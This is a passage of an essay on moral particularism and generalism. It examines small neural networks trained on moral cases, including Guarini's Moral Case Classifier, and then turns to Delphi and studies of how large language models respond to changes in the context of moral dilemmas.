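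No purely additive rule can do this. Such a rule has the form f·w + c·v + b, where w and v are fixed weights and b is a constant. Changing f from 0 to 1 adds w whatever c is, but w would have to be 1 for the concerts and −1 for the hangings.

The reversal is easy to miss if researchers ask only whether an act is right or wrong. The additive rule f − 2c gives the four cases scores of 0, 1, −2 and −1, so it classifies the enjoyable concert as good and both hangings as bad, just as the network does. But it wrongly scores the hanging the crowd enjoyed higher than the one that bored them. To find out whether a judge or a machine treats pleasure holistically, researchers have to ask which hanging was worse.

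A generalist can reply that the network is itself a finite pattern, and that one sentence describes how it treats pleasure: pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in another's suffering, in which case it counts against. Hooker (2000), in *Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad*, proposes a rule of this kind, in which non-sadistic pleasure is always a moral plus and sadistic pleasure is always a moral minus, although other considerations can outweigh either.

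The arithmetic supports Hooker. Let n be 1 for non-sadistic pleasure and s be 1 for sadistic pleasure. Since all pleasure is one or the other, f = n + s. The hidden unit is 1 exactly when there is sadistic pleasure, so h = s. Substituting these gives

f − c − 2h = (n + s) − c − 2s = n − c − s

This is a purely additive rule in which each feature has a fixed valence. Only the list of features has changed, and the scores are the same. Dancy would object that Hooker has counted an enabling condition as part of the reason, but Hooker has since called the distinction between reasons and enablers unnecessary.

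Hooker also discusses a third view, which starts from an argument by Noah Lemos. When a wicked person enjoys someone's suffering, part of what seems so bad is that this person receives a benefit they don't deserve. If so, the pleasure must be a benefit, and perhaps benefits always count in favour of an act. On this view, the injustice is a further reason against the act, and because it always at least cancels the benefit, people mistakenly think the pleasure counted for nothing. The original formula already fits this view, since pleasure always adds 1 and the hidden unit subtracts 2 for the injustice.

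So the same four scores fit a holist, a generalist with more finely described features and a generalist who thinks that pleasure is always good. Looking inside the network helps a little. If an experimenter holds h at 0 in the case of the enjoyable hanging, the score is 0, which is 1 higher than for the boring one. Pleasure therefore has a direct positive effect in this network, which h normally outweighs. Someone could instead build a network that produces the same table in a different way, with separate hidden units for n and s and no direct connection from f. Holding s at 0 in that network would give the enjoyable hanging a score of −1, the same as the boring one. Neither result shows whether sadistic pleasure is actually worth something, which is an ethical question.

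### How long a rule can get

The one-sentence summary was possible because there were only two features. A complete table has one row for each combination of features, so n yes-or-no features require 2ⁿ rows. That is 4 rows for 2 features, 1,024 for 10 and more than a billion for 30.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that learning requires some regularity. If the verdict in each row were independent of the others, nobody could learn the table from examples. Someone who had judged 1,000 different cases with 20 features would have seen about 0.1 per cent of the rows and would know nothing about the rest.

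The regularity may still be nothing like a principle. For example, a network with 20 inputs, 24 hidden units (as many as Guarini's) and one output has 480 weights on the connections into its hidden units, 24 on the connections out of them, and 25 thresholds, one for each hidden and output unit. Those 529 numbers determine the verdict in all 1,048,576 rows. They are a finite pattern that extends to new cases, as step 4 requires, but no one could hold them in mind or offer them as advice.

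Whether the 529 numbers count as a rule depends on what rules are for. Even generalists don't count every pattern as a moral principle. If moral differences always depend on descriptive ones, then a complete table of descriptions and verdicts must exist in theory. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports general agreement that such a table would not be a moral principle. It would be extremely long, contain irrelevant information and explain nothing. The 529 numbers are far shorter, but it isn't obvious that they explain any better why an act is wrong.

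This leaves a gap between steps 4 and 5. If any finite pattern counts as a principle, the argument succeeds, but it refutes a claim that many particularists don't need to make. If a principle has to be something a person could think or say, the argument shows only that there is a pattern, which might be too long to be a principle. Guarini, who tested Dancy's suggestion on small networks, makes this distinction in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) by asking whether a standard is "surveyable", meaning limited in length and complexity. Guarini had already used network research in *Mind, morals, and reasons* (1996) to argue that moral knowledge can be general even if it isn't useful to see it as a set of exceptionless rules.

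The regularity might also come from the learners. Any setting of the 529 numbers produces some output for every row, and two networks with similar designs and training will often produce similar outputs for rows they weren't trained on. People might apply "wrong" consistently because they have similar brains and upbringings, which is close to McDowell's view that the shape comes from us. Tsu adds that calling acts similar makes no sense without a measure of similarity. Jadeite and nephrite, the two minerals called jade, differ in structure and chemistry but might count as alike by some other measure.

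Jade, however, is a poor example of a concept without a pattern, because "jadeite or nephrite" is a short rule that also works on stones nobody has dug up yet. And if the consistency of moral judgment does come from the learners, a pattern still connects descriptions to their verdicts, though only creatures like them would have any reason to pick it out.

### Prototypes and degrees of typicality

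Jackson, Pettit and Smith foresaw the appeal to prototypes and replied that a prototype is only another disjunction. If an act is wrong when it shares enough of the central features of wrong acts, a generalist can list those features with "or" between them, and the list is a pattern.

Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, raises two objections to treating a prototype as a disjunctive rule. First, a prototype joins its features with "and" rather than "or", because only the most typical members of a category have all of them. Second, members can be more or less typical, and a disjunction doesn't explain why one of two acts that satisfy it is a better example than the other.

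Both objections work against a simple list with "or" in it. They work less well against a weighted sum with a threshold, which is a more natural way to spell out "shares enough of the features". Suppose there are six things that a bad dinner guest does:

- arrives an hour late
- brings nothing
- insults the cook
- reads their phone at the table
- breaks a glass and hides it
- leaves without saying thank you

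Each is worth one point, and three points make a bad guest.

The worst possible guest does all six things, so the prototype joins its features with "and", as Tsu says it should. But one bad guest might do only the first three and another only the last three, so they share nothing except being bad guests. The rule is still equivalent to a disjunction of 20 alternatives, one for each way of choosing three items from six. It also allows for degrees, because a guest with six points is a more typical bad guest than one with three. If people take longer over cases near the threshold, the rule would even account for Rosch's penguin example.

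So a rule-based theory can also explain degrees of typicality, and Tsu is wrong to treat them as something only a prototype theory can explain. Tsu could reply that a weighted sum is a prototype theory written as arithmetic. That seems fair, but it means that a prototype can also be a rule.

The sum uses a single number for how typical an act is and how bad it is, though the two can differ. A more typical bad dinner guest is also a worse one, but poisoning someone by post is an unusual way to commit murder and no less wrong than stabbing them. A model of moral judgment would need separate measures for how typical an act is and how bad it is.

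Like any plain weighted sum, this one is also atomistic, so it adds a point for reading the phone even if the guest is a surgeon on call. Comparing cases directly with a single prototype is atomistic too. For yes-or-no features, the squared distance between a case and a prototype is the number of features on which they differ. If the prototype is the worst guest, reading the phone reduces a guest's squared distance from it by one, whatever else is true of them.

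Churchland's account avoids this problem because its prototypes are in the space of hidden activity, where the network has already recombined the inputs. In the network for pleasure, h recombines them. Adding a prototype in that space neither increases the holism nor reduces it to a set of fixed reasons.

### What a wise person has to know

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, in their 2006 book *Generalism as a Regulative Ideal*, argue instead from the success of people with practical wisdom, who can judge reliably in a wide range of new situations. Such people have limited minds like everyone else. McKeever and Ridge argue that they could be this reliable only if the features that can matter morally were few enough to manage, and that a set of principles could then specify those features.

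McKeever and Ridge accept holism. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, they explain that their view requires only a finite number of possible reasons and a finite number of enablers and defeaters that affect those reasons in regular ways. The network for pleasure is a small example. It has one reason and one condition that reverses it, and someone who knows both can judge any case the network can represent.

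Tsu doubts that the list of exceptions stays manageable. Coercion can remove the reason to keep a promise, as Jack's threat did, but if you force a man to promise not to hurt innocent people, he still has a reason to keep his word. Promises to kill a friend's enemy or strangle the neighbour's cat give you no reason to act. A general exception for immoral promises covers those two, but not a promise the other person asked you to forget or a foolish promise you made to yourself.

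That makes about five conditions, which is untidy but manageable for almost anyone. Ross listed seven duties, so five conditions for each would make 35, far fewer than the rules in a driving code. Tsu is right that nobody has shown the list to be complete.

Tsu also worries that almost anything can matter in the right setting, so it seems that no finite list could include everything relevant. For example, the colour of your shoelaces matters if you promised your girlfriend to wear yellow ones. Ross's distinction between derived and underived duties helps answer this worry. Dancy illustrates it with a father who ought to travel to London because his son is expecting him. This duty comes from a more general duty to keep promises, so no one needs a separate principle about London. The colour of your shoelaces can likewise matter because of the duty to keep promises.

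Tsu argues that even if a complete list existed, wise people don't seem to use it. Someone who has promised to meet their wife for dinner doesn't first check whether she threatened them. Tsu thinks they can't be checking unconsciously either, because there would be too much to check. Tsu compares this with Daniel Dennett's story of a robot that has to remove a bomb from a wagon before pulling the wagon out of a room. The bomb goes off while the robot is still working out which facts are relevant.

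The robot fails because it considers the possibilities one at a time. A network can check all its exceptions at once, just as it could check the rules that Churchland thought too slow to use. This answers the objection about unconscious checking, but only for features that the network has inputs for. Someone has to decide to include an input for coercion, and in a small network that decision settles much of what counts as relevant before training begins.

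Other critics think McKeever and Ridge credit wise people with too much. Their article mentions Schroeder, who holds that a more modest wisdom doesn't require exceptionless principles, and Leibowitz, who regards moral wisdom as a skill that can fail in utterly new circumstances. To judge every row in the table of 2ⁿ rows correctly, a person would need to grasp the whole pattern. But someone who does well on the rows that come up in ordinary life might have learned something that fails on other rows, and it could take observers years to notice the difference.

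### Moral education

Hooker doubts that particularists will ever give an adequate account of moral education. In *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education*, Nate Jackson (2016), who is sympathetic to Dancy, notes that Hooker doesn't elaborate but thinks the challenge is serious. Dancy had written that a good judge brings to a situation only a "contentless ability" to see what matters, and owes this ability to a successful moral education. He suggests that it is probably too late for most of us to get such an education.

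Jackson fills the gap with John Dewey's theory of habit. A person who walks and a person who uses a wheelchair notice different features of the same street because they have different habits of getting around, and neither consults a rule about kerbs to do so. Jackson argues that children who take part in kind acts likewise form a habit that makes certain features of later situations stand out. The habit changes as other people accept or dispute the children's descriptions and actions.

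A network also learns this way, by responding to a case and being corrected. Both accounts defeat the strongest version of Hooker's charge, which would be that no one can become sensitive to moral features without first being given a rule. But they leave open whether the resulting habit contains a rule. A habit of noticing both pleasure and whose suffering it depends on could follow exactly the pattern in the four-row table.

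Hooker's charge is harder to answer as a point about teaching. Parents correct their children's responses, but they also say "you promised" and "how would you like it?" The philosopher Andy Clark thinks rules that summarize past judgments are important when people solve moral problems together. Constantine Sandis, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposes a compromise. He holds that virtues such as kindness are always good, so "be kind" is a sound lesson, but it doesn't follow that one should always do the kind thing.

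Jackson's example involves some teaching of this sort. Children at Jackson's church raised money to buy livestock for families in need, and Jackson believes this gave them an experience of the value of charity that they could use elsewhere. But adults helped them work out what the families needed and which animals might provide it, and presumably said something about why a family should have a goat.

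## Small neural networks trained on moral cases

Between 2006 and 2013, Guarini trained several small networks to classify cases of killing and letting die as permissible or impermissible. The work took up Dancy's suggestion that a network might learn right from wrong without moral rules. Guarini explains in *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011) that the aim was to understand how people reason about ethics, not to build ethical sensitivity into care robots or weapons.

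### The first network and its contrast cases

In *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, Guarini (2006) trained a neural network on 22 cases. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, gives the example of Jack killing Jill, which is permissible if it saves innocent lives but impermissible if Jack makes a lot of money. The trained network then classified 38 further cases. Wallach describes it as relatively good at this but doesn't give a score.

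Most cases came in two versions, with Jack and Jill swapping roles. Without both versions, the network could become biased. Suppose that in the training set Jack kills only to save innocent people and Jill kills only for money. The input for "Jill" then predicts the verdict as well as the input for money does, and training will strengthen the weights on both.

Contrast cases, which differ in a single feature, can expose a network's mistakes. Suppose it classifies killing in self-defence as permissible for Jack but not for Jill, and the cases are otherwise identical. At least one classification has to change, because the killer's identity shouldn't matter. Guarini examined this way of testing and revising classifications, and concluded that particularists may have some legitimate insights but may underestimate the importance of certain kinds of principle.

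The example of Jack and Jill suggests why. The pair reveals a mistake only to someone who thinks the killer's sex is irrelevant, which sounds like a general claim. A particularist could reply that a person can see that sex is irrelevant here without having a view about every other case. But that person still has to decide which of the two verdicts to give up, and the pair doesn't show which one is wrong.

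The network classified cases one at a time and, as Wallach reports, could not produce a principle or a rationale for its verdicts. Guarini thought that more developed artificial moral agents would need to do so.

### The Moral Case Classifier

Guarini called the later network the Moral Case Classifier. It has 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and 1 output unit. Each case begins with Jack or Jill, who either kills the other or allows the other to die. One or more of six possible motives and eight possible consequences may follow. Every phrase has its own pattern of values across the eight input units.

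Guarini's *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* includes a case in which Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge, with a target of −1, for impermissible. In another case, Jill kills Jack to defend herself and the innocent, and saves many innocent lives, and the target is 1.

If any set of motives could go with any set of consequences, there would be 2 × 2 × 2⁶ × 2⁸ = 65,536 possible cases. Guarini used 59 for training and 267 for testing, together about 0.5 per cent of the total. The connections from input to hidden units and from hidden units to output have 216 weights (8 × 24 + 24), so the network may have been able to memorize its 59 training cases, and only its performance on the test cases can show whether it learned anything more general.

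Guarini trained the network in two ways. Suppose the suffering in "Jill kills Jack in self-defence; many innocents suffer" makes an otherwise permissible killing impermissible. In training on whole cases, the target is 0 (no verdict) until the last phrase, so the targets after "in self-defence" and "many innocents suffer" are 0 and −1 (impermissible). In training on subcases, the killing in self-defence also gets a verdict, so the targets are 1 (permissible) and −1.

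Subcase training worked far better than whole-case training. Some networks could learn only from subcases, and those that could learn from either always learned faster from subcases. One likely reason is that whole-case training can give the same input different targets. "Jill kills Jack in self-defence" has a target of 1 if it is a complete case but 0 if more phrases follow, and nothing in the input up to that point distinguishes the two. Subcase training removes this conflict and corrects the network immediately after the phrase that changed the verdict.

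Neither of Guarini's two 2013 papers gives an overall accuracy for the 267 test cases. The clearest result, in *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons*, concerns 66 of them in which the act frees someone from an imposed burden. Guarini reports that the network classified all 33 killings as impermissible and all 33 cases of allowing someone to die as permissible, as intended. This was an easy test, because the verdict in these cases depends entirely on whether the agent kills someone or allows them to die, and the training set had four examples of each.

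### Finding the main directions

Casebeer had proposed training a network on people's moral responses and applying principal components analysis to it. Guarini did something similar, but personally chose the verdicts. Each case is a point in the network's 24-dimensional state space. Principal components analysis rotates the axes of this space so that the first lies along the direction in which the points vary most. Each later axis lies along the direction with the most remaining variation, at right angles to all the earlier ones.

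Let h be the list of hidden values for one case, m the average list over all n cases, and S the covariance matrix, a table of how much each unit varies and how much each pair of units varies together:

S = (1/n) Σ (h − m)(h − m)ᵀ

The first principal component is the direction v, of length 1, that maximizes the variance vᵀSv. It satisfies Sv = λv, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of S and equals the variance along v. A case's score on the component is v · (h − m).

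For example, four cases might produce activations of (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1) in two hidden units. The average is (0, 0), each unit has a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is 2. The first component points along (1, 1) and has a variance of 4.5, and the second points along (1, −1) and has a variance of 0.5. Each case's score on the first component therefore captures 90 per cent of the variation. That score is about 2.1 for the first two cases and −2.1 for the others.

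In the Moral Case Classifier, the first component separated all 326 cases by verdict, with the impermissible ones above zero and the permissible ones below. Any network that gives two verdicts has to separate the cases along some direction, because its output unit works from a weighted sum of the hidden values. That direction need not be the first component, which is the direction in which the cases vary most.

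To look at more components at once, Guarini drew each case as a cone that showed 14 of them. The cone's position showed three components, its width and height one each, the direction of its tip three, and the colours of its base and shell three each.

The order of the cases is more informative than the split. In general, killing, revenge and the suffering of innocents move a case towards the impermissible end of the first component, while self-defence, freedom from an imposed burden and relief from extreme suffering move it towards the permissible end. Cone height, which shows the fifth component, has a similar pattern among the permissible cases. Guarini found that cones are tall for cases in which the act brings freedom from a burden or saves many innocent lives, and even taller for cases in which it does both.

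### A forbidden killing among the permissible cases

Guarini wanted the network to imitate someone who accepts Thomson's verdict about the violinist but rejects abortion after rape. Such a person may think that unplugging the violinist only allows him to die, whereas abortion kills. So Guarini trained the network to classify allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing for the same purpose as impermissible.

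Guarini's case C is one test of the result. In it, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, which also spares her nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. Jack represents the fetus in a very difficult pregnancy that resulted from rape. The network classifies C as impermissible, and C is on the impermissible side of the first component, but it is closer to the permissible cases by Mahalanobis distance.

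Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the average of a group, taking into account how the group is spread out:

D = √((h − m)ᵀS⁻¹(h − m))

Here, m and S are the average and covariance matrix of that group alone. In one dimension, D is the distance from the average divided by the standard deviation. In several uncorrelated dimensions, D is the square root of the sum of the squares of these ratios, one for each dimension.

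A case can end up like C because it shares other features with the permissible cases. Suppose the first component tracks the verdict and the second tracks burdens. The permissible cases average (−3.5, 2), the impermissible ones average (3.5, −2), and all the standard deviations are 1. A case at (0.5, 2) is just on the impermissible side of the first component, but its distance from the permissible average is 4, while its distance from the impermissible average is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

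A difference in spread can have the same effect. Suppose the component for the verdict is the only one. The permissible cases average −2 with a standard deviation of 2, and the impermissible ones average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A case at 1 is three units from the permissible average and one from the impermissible average. But its Mahalanobis distances are 3/2 = 1.5 and 1/0.5 = 2, so it counts as closer to the permissible cases because they are more varied.

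Guarini explains C's position in the space by the features it shares with many permissible training cases, which also involved freedom from a burden, from being bedridden or from an invasion of privacy. On this explanation, these features still affect C's position even though killing outweighs them in the verdict. If so, C provides a measurement that Churchland's account lacked, showing that an outweighed reason can still affect where a trained network places a case. But Guarini doesn't report how widely the cases in each group were spread, so the spread might explain some of the result.

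Guarini thinks a mismatch like this could help explain why Thomson's argument surprises people. Someone who forbids abortion after rape may already sense that it resembles the violinist case, without knowing which features make the two seem alike. Once they admit the resemblance, they have to treat the cases alike or point to a difference that matters.

But they could also restore consistency by forbidding both. The distance between two cases is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which verdict should change. Guarini suggests that if abortion after rape is closer to the group of permissible cases as a whole, the person might reason from the violinist to abortion instead of the other way round. That is a prediction about how people change their minds, and it could be wrong even if the network behaves as Guarini describes.

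### Are there moral standards in the network?

Guarini argues that the network uses implicit contributory standards. They are contributory in the weak sense, with a fixed direction but a varying weight. They are implicit because they exist only in the connection weights. (Guarini also suggests that a further process could read them out and state them.)

Guarini tested features separately to find out whether each counts for or against an act. The network classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although it had never trained on this case without a motive or consequence. Guarini then replaced the action with a pattern the network had never received, giving "Jill _____ Jack and freedom from imposed burden results", and the network classified this as permissible. So killing seems to count against an act and freedom from a burden in favour of it, with killing outweighing freedom when both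 are present.

As Guarini recognizes, the three verdicts can't rule out the rival interpretation that killing-to-be-free counts against the act as an indivisible whole. They also can't rule out a change of valence. The network for pleasure gave the same pattern of verdicts for an enjoyable concert, a boring hanging and an enjoyable hanging, even though the pleasure made the hanging worse.

If adding freedom to a killing makes it less bad, that would show outweighing. The first component gives Guarini better evidence of this, because adding freedom generally moves a case towards the permissible end. That would be hard to explain if the features made no separate contributions. But the trend allows for exceptions, which are what a holist would look for. A list of every pair of cases that differ only in whether the act brings freedom, with both scores, would be more convincing than the overall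 trend.

A particularist could also reject Mahalanobis distance. Guarini chose it partly because it works for groups with many kinds of distribution, and would accept a better measure. Guarini adds that contributory standards are compatible with many measures, so a critic would have to explain similarity without such standards. The reply is fair for the order of cases on the first component, which doesn't depend on Mahalanobis distance.

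It doesn't save Guarini's more detailed explanation of C, on which freedom outweighs killing in the weights that lead to the hidden units, and killing outweighs freedom in the weights that lead to the output. The first component also measures the hidden units, and it already puts C on the impermissible side, so whether freedom outweighs killing at that level depends on the measure. The output unit responds to a case's position along one direction, while Mahalanobis distance combines all 24 dimensions and magnifies those in which the group varies least. The two can give different results for C without any change in how the network weighs killing against freedom.

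The bigger problem is that Guarini may have built the standards into the training data. Guarini chose the verdicts, and a person who labels cases by weighing self-defence against revenge will produce a training set that fits contributory standards. Subcase training also teaches the network what difference each added phrase makes. Some of the labels also fit a total standard, since all 37 killings for freedom from a burden, across the training and test sets, are labelled impermissible.

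So the simulations can't show that moral learning has to produce contributory standards, but they show that a learner can acquire something like them from cases, without anyone stating them. Dancy therefore can't count these networks as evidence for particularism. A fairer test of holism would train the same network on verdicts in which some features count for an act in one case and against it in another, then check it on new combinations of those features.

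### From local to holistic reasons

Guarini prefers to ask how "nonlocal" reasons are. The more a reason's contribution depends on other features of the case, the more nonlocal the reason is. This gives a range of positions between atomism and the strongest kinds of holism.

| Position | How a feature contributes |
|---|---|
| Atomism | Always in the same direction and by the same amount |
| Contributory standard with a varying weight | In the same direction, but other features can strengthen or weaken it |
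| Contributory standard with enablers and disablers | In the same direction, if it meets a manageable list of conditions |
| Moderate holism | In a default direction, which the context can cancel or reverse |
| Extreme holism | In a direction that exists only in context, with no default |
| Ultra holism | Not separately at all, because only the whole case counts |

Moral judgment can be very sensitive to context even if only the weight of a feature varies. Guarini gives two cases in which killing counts against the act, but planning can change how much. If bank robbers plan in detail how to kill the tellers, the planning makes the killing worse. If a country defending itself plans how to fight within the laws of war, the planning may make the killing less bad, because it stops the killing from escalating.

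Contributory standards give way to particularism when the list of conditions is no longer surveyable, meaning that nobody could use it as a premise in practical reasoning. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* treats the limit as an empirical question. Guarini's example of an unsurveyable principle fills 1,000 encyclopaedia volumes, though Guarini suspects that even one would be too long. The limit depends on who or what is using the list, since Guarini estimates that the code of one version of the Debian operating system would also fill about 1,000 volumes, and computers run it without difficulty.

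If nobody can list everything that strengthens or weakens the reason against killing, people can still say that killing counts against an act, but not how much. They can't say even whether it will count against an act in the next case if nobody can list what disables or reverses the reason. A complete principle might still exist, but Guarini would not call it a standard, because nobody could use it for guidance.

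Guarini applies a similar limit to comparing cases. A hundred cases allow about a million comparisons of the form "this case is more similar to that one than to the other". Checking all of them for consistency with a truth table would take 2 to the power of a million steps, so people can only compare a few cases in an argument. That conclusion seems right, but a truth table makes the task look harder than it is, because comparisons that all come from one set of measured distances are automatically consistent.

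Guarini objects that ultra holism leaves no basis for similarity between cases. If the parts of a case make no contribution, one case cannot be more similar to a second case than to a third, and a learner could not use old cases to judge a new one.

Guarini makes a similar objection to extreme holism. If features have no default directions, a learner apparently has to store each case separately, like an entry in a table. But a learner can sometimes generalize without defaults. Suppose bluntness is right with people who want it and wrong with people who want tact, and the reverse is true of tact. If both kinds of people are equally common, bluntness counts in favour of an act as often as against it, so it has no obvious default. But a person could learn this pattern from a few friends and apply it to a stranger. Guarini could answer that the stranger's wishes are an enabler, which makes this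 a surveyable standard. In that case, generalizing requires a regular connection between features and context, but not defaults.

Guarini uses contrast cases to argue against moderate holism. A large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping many people inside. In one version, they can only save themselves by killing him. In another, they have to wound him gravely, and in a third, they only have to ask him to exert himself a little. Killing him is morally more like wounding him than like asking him to exert himself. This would be hard to explain if saving the people inside had disabled the reason against killing.

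The contrast cases are useful here because, even if all three acts are permissible, the similarities suggest that the reason against killing was outweighed, not disabled. A moderate holist can accept this, since on that view a reason can keep its default direction in the cave and lose it elsewhere. Guarini objects to Dancy's test for a default, under which a reason needs explaining only when it departs from its usual direction. When Guarini tells colleagues that killing still counts against the act in the cave, they often ask why, even though the reason has kept its usual direction.

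Guarini also describes a possible result that would fit neither side neatly. The mathematics of a state space might show that features have strong tendencies to count in particular directions, and that nobody could master the space without them, even though there were too many exceptions to list. Guarini doesn't claim that this is true of the Moral Case Classifier, and thinks the classifier is probably too simple.

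### Features chosen in advance

The Moral Case Classifier receives a phrase stating whether Jill acted in self-defence, a question a jury might spend a week deciding. The network shows that a small system can combine such features and generalise to new combinations, but not how anyone comes to notice the features, which many particularists consider the hard part of moral judgment.

Guarini illustrates the problem with two cases: Jack rapes Jill, and Huey enslaves Dewey. Both are violations of autonomy, but their descriptions share no features. Someone who learns the concept of autonomy may suddenly see the resemblance, whereas the network would have to train again on new descriptions of its old cases, which doesn't seem much like sudden insight. Guarini considers adding a second system that infers missing features and passes them to the network. But whether autonomy is at stake may depend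 partly on how one has already classified the case, so the two systems could not simply work one after the other.

When a network receives a case phrase by phrase, the order of the phrases can affect its verdict even when it should make no difference. *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence* compares two networks to explore whether the mechanisms behind such errors also have benefits.

Later networks don't need a designer to supply a list of moral features. Lauer, Müller and Hopp (2025) trained a convolutional network, which builds its own features from pixels, to sort pictures into ten moral categories. Other classifiers have been trained directly on written descriptions, and contrast cases are again a useful check on them. In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) tested classifiers trained on Moral Stories, a dataset of short narratives about everyday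 choices. Changing only three to five words reduced accuracy to as low as 51 per cent, which is about chance if the two labels were equally common.

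## How large language models judge everyday moral cases and changes of context

A language model is a much larger network than Guarini's, trained to predict text. It can take a case as an ordinary sentence instead of a list of chosen features. Since 2021, researchers have tested such models on thousands of everyday cases and on slightly altered versions of those cases. The models' verdicts change with context, but some of the changes that affect the verdicts have little to do with right and wrong.

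### Delphi

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) introduced Delphi, a language model that reads a short description of an act and gives a verdict such as "it's rude". They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments from crowd workers. The public sent Delphi more than four million queries.

Small details changed Delphi's verdicts. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing a bear to save a child was okay, and that killing a bear to please a child was wrong. It also judged that throwing a ball was okay, throwing a metal ball was dangerous, and throwing a meatball was rude. On cases that Delphi had not trained on, its verdict matched the crowd's 92.8 per cent of the time. GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, matched the crowd's verdict 60.2 per cent of the time.

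The three verdicts on the bear follow the same pattern as the three on Jill and are just as hard to interpret. Saving the child may have outweighed the reason against killing, or it may have disabled that reason. Delphi also called helping a friend good and helping a friend spread fake news bad. Helping a friend may have counted in favour of the act both times, or it may have counted against it the second time. To find out, someone would have to ask Delphi whether helping a friend spread fake news is worse than spreading it alone. The first version of Delphi could compare two acts, though the public demo later dropped the option.

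Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) returned to Delphi in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They wrote 259 situations that add context to simple acts, such as ignoring a phone call or mowing the lawn, and compared how the added context changed Delphi's verdicts and people's. Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as the human one, but agreement fell to 74.5 per cent when they also counted the size of the move. Comparing these changes tests context sensitivity better than measuring overall accuracy does, because a model can score well overall just by learning that stealing is usually bad.

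The same paper suggests that detailed cases make good training material. A model trained only on bare acts, such as "speaking", was 87.1 per cent accurate. One trained on a mixture of bare acts and detailed ones, such as "speaking loudly in a library", was 89.7 per cent accurate with a training set one-seventh the size. Particularists would expect something like this, since they think people learn what matters from cases and not from general labels for acts.

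Delphi also made mistakes that few people would make, such as misjudging the query "mass genocide for greater good". It also called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive. To look for social bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of all the statements and 6.1 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. Changing "have" to "should have" cut the overall figure to 0.2 per cent. The drop may partly reflect a real difference in meaning, because the first wording can be read as a description of how the world is.

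Delphi Hybrid is one attempt to repair Delphi by adding rules. It splits an act, such as shooting a bear to save your child, into parts and collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts, the whole act and paraphrases. It adds verdicts from ten general rules, including "do not kill", that the philosopher Bernard Gert proposed. A program then looks for the final verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. Because each rule supplies only one judgment among several, the rules work more like contributory standards than total ones. Still, a generalist could fairly point out that Delphi learned from cases and its developers then turned to principles to improve it.

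### Predicting judgments and making them

Delphi's makers called it a model of descriptive ethics, which records what people think is right without judging whether they are correct. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, replied that Delphi could not be purely descriptive. They argued that because moral judgments are claims about how things ought to be, a system that produces them on request creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers intend.

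Their argument becomes clearer when the crd workers disagree. If half of them think an act is wrong and half think it is fine, a survey can report both views, but a system that gives one answer has to choose between them. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, extend the objection to all models of this kind. They add that societies change their norms through debate and dissent, which an average of existing opinions can't replace.

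They also complain that many of the judgments aren't moral ones. Delphi rated drinking soy milk as bad for someone allergic to soy, but nobody would call that person immoral for drinking it. Delphi's only information about a case is the phrase it receives, and Talat and colleagues doubt that anyone can know in advance what further context a moral decision requires. Particularists raise much the same doubt about moral principles.

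Jiang and colleagues maintain in their 2025 paper that Delphi predicts moral judgments and does not prescribe a moral truth. They say that learning from many people's views reduces the influence of the researchers' own values, but accept that some value-laden choices were inevitable and that many people can share a prejudice. Their remedy comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that ethical theory should use principles and judgments about cases to correct each other.

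This is a good defence of collecting the data, but it doesn't fully answer the objection to the verdicts. "Most American crowd workers would call this wrong" is a prediction that a survey could refute, while "It's wrong" is a moral claim that could be false even if every crowd worker agreed with it. Delphi's makers could have had it give the first kind of answer. The 92.8 per cent measures how well Delphi predicts the judgments of a group of mostly white, educated Americans, and it would be just as high if the group were mistaken.

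### Two kinds of sensitivity

A sign by a swimming pool may forbid running, but most people would let a lifeguard run to someone who was drowning. Another early study, *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) by Zhijing Jin and colleagues, compared language models with human judgments about when it is acceptable to break a rule. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, report that Jin and colleagues found that models failed to apply rules flexibly in new contexts.

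Flexibility in moral judgment is useful only when it responds to the right things. A model can change its verdict because the case has changed, or because someone has told the same story differently or pushed for another answer. If Jill learns that she made a promise because Jack threatened her, she has a reason to judge the promise differently, but reading the same facts in the third person gives her no such reason. Particularists describe only sensitivity to changes in the case.

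In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), Julia Haas and colleagues call for tests of how moral decisions respond to a range of moral and non-moral factors. The recent studies mostly focus on sensitivity to one kind of factor or the other.

### Twenty-two models and three changes of context

Sauter and Schirmer started with dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has kidnapped some hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. They altered the dilemmas in three ways:

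- The consequentialist version spells out the benefits of breaking the rule, here that it could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
- The emotional version describes the suffering vividly, with terrified screams and pleas for help on a recording.
- The relational version replaces the strangers with people close to the person deciding, so the hostages become "your family".

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, drafted the alterations, and the researchers reviewed them. The final dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, has 302 original dilemmas and 585 altered versions. Sauter and Schirmer gave them to 22 models from six developers. The newest were GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released in the second half of 2025.

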